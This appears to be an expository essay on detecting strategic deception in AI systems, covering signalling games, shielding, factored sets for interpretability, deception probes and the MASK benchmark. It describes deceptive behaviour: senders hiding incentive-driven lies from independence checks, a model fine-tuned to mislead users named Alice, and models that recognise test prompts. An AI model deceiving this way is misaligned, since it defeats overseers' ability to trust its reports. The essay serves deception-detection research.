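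But S always takes the same action, so its action is independent of everything under all three notions, and a search for unwanted dependence would find nothing. T is deceived because S's action doesn't depend on S's strength, and T needed a signal that did. Developers therefore have to check both that a system's reports depend on the facts and that they depend on nothing else once the facts are fixed.

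A second game from Sahbane and colleagues shows why it matters to hold the facts fixed. T bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. S knows the number and sends T a message. S normally gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten, S gains more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). S can exploit this by sending the next number up in those cases and the true number otherwise.

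S sends 0, 1 and 2 equally often whichever incentive it has, so someone who compares its messages with its incentives will find them independent. The true number hides the incentive just as a random key hides a message. A checker who also knows the true number can work out S's incentive exactly from each message. Even a relational check then detects the dependence, because S never sends the true number when a wrong bet would pay more.

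Sahbane and colleagues trained players in both games with two safeguards. The first removes the path from S's signal to T's decision during training, so S can't learn to influence T. S became honest in the war game but learned nothing in the second game, where influencing T is the only way to score. The second safeguard, *shielding*, checks each new policy against the definition of deception and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. To do so, it tested every possible state of the game, which may be impractical for larger problems, and it needed a safe policy to start from.

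Ward and colleagues also give graphical criteria for deception, and report using their results to mitigate deception in reinforcement learning agents and language models. Applying their definition still requires knowing what each player would do in situations that never arise. In a small game, a player's policy specifies this, but developers of a language model have to find it out by experiment.

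### Blue, grue and neurons

Garrabrant has suggested that factored sets might help people see what concepts an AI system is using. As the coloured symbol example showed, factored sets can sometimes identify number and colour as more basic than "grue", which means a green 0 or a blue 1. In conversation with Filan, Garrabrant proposed that the neurons of a trained network may be like grue. The network may be working with other quantities that the neurons mix together, even though we tend to treat each neuron as a separate thing.

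Suppose an analyst records two neurons, each either on or off. The first is on in 10% of conversations. The second is on 70% of the time when the first is on and 30% of the time when it is off, so the two are dependent. But their XOR is 1 in 30% of conversations whether the first neuron is on or off, so the XOR is independent of the first neuron. The analyst could therefore treat the first neuron and the XOR as the basic concepts and the second neuron as a combination of them. Perhaps the first neuron represents whether the conversation looks like a test, and the XOR whether the user is asking about money. An analyst who looked only at single neurons would miss the second concept.

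Filan objected that identifying good concepts is a different problem from identifying the concepts a system uses. The XOR may be a natural way to divide the conversations even if it plays no part in the network's calculations. Garrabrant did not expect to apply the mathematics directly to networks, and described the result as a proof of concept that "blue" differs from "grue" in a way one can detect in raw data. Filan also found the existing alternatives unsatisfying. In one, researchers list concepts in advance and then check whether single neurons or random combinations of neurons match them better.

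The number of partitions is a problem here too. For just ten on-or-off neurons, it already has more than 1,900 digits.

### What counts as an example of deception?

Many researchers are trying the more direct approach of training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity and labels it as honest or deceptive. To test a probe, they need examples that they can confidently label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has enough. Their paper focuses on *strategic* deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

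One difficulty is distinguishing strategy from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. Researchers have fine-tuned a language model to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Any probabilistic test would quickly reveal that its answers depend on the user's name. But Smith and colleagues think the model is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything.

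Developers could also test whether a model's false answers are independent of what its audience already believes. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model that deceives strategically has reason to change its story for someone who knows the truth, while one responding by reflex would give the same false answer.

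Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that says something false while playing a part may not be lying, just as an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. The MASK benchmark assigns a model a role, such as a guard at a secret facility who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the guard's posture and gaze. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found the prompts unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher.

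A comparison between tests and ordinary use is unreliable if the model takes both versions of a prompt for fiction, or both for tests. The developers have then changed the setting described in the prompt, but not what the model believes about it. A finding of independence would not show how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it hard to make it drop the claim under ordinary questioning. If Gemini now believes that it is Qwen, it is mistaken, not lying. So the developers should hold the system's beliefs constant, rather than the facts, when they check whether its reports depend on the setting, but they can't observe those beliefs directly. Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of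 what it wants, but a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. Developers could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but a deceptive response would be labelled honest if the model didn't write out its intention. Developers could also look for statements that the model knows to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but developers would still have to establish what the model knows. Smith and colleagues don't regard the problems as insurmountable, and see promise in studying systems that act as well as talk, because a system's actions can contradict what it says.

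### From algorithms to intentions

Even perfect labels might not be enough to build a detector. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) points out that deception is a description of what a system believes and wants, whereas research on the internals of neural networks describes algorithms. Sometimes the two descriptions match. In some models, for example, researchers have found a single direction in the internal activity that reliably makes the model refuse a request. If there were such a direction for deception, a detector could simply measure it.

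There may be no separate mechanism for deception. A chess program that searches through possible moves may "know" that one move is better than another, although no single part of the program holds that fact. Angelou and Smith compare the search for a deception mechanism to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

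Factored sets can represent such a state because any partition of the worlds counts as a variable. "Is the system deceiving its user?" is therefore a variable, even if its history includes every factor in the network. But to define that variable, someone has to say in which worlds the system is deceiving its user, which is the labelling problem again.

Angelou and Smith suggest breaking strategic deception into abilities that are easier to study, such as predicting what a user believes or recognising a test. They admit this may fail if some of those abilities are also spread through the network in a way that nobody can summarise.

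*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how an agent should act when others may be deceiving it. Its causal model separates acts that change a variable from acts that only change what others see when they investigate it. For example, claiming to be the detective in the party game Mafia doesn't change a player's role. A player who understands this can ask who would have reason to make the claim, including a loyal player who lies to protect the real detective. Fritzen and colleagues leave tests in actual games to future work, and note that the computation needed for planning in their model grows exponentially with the number of players and actions.

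No published experiment appears to have used factored sets or possibilistic independence to detect deception in an AI model. A first experiment could use a system like the one that misleads Alice. The developers would already know that the user's name is a source of the system's wrong answers, so they could check whether the method identifies it.
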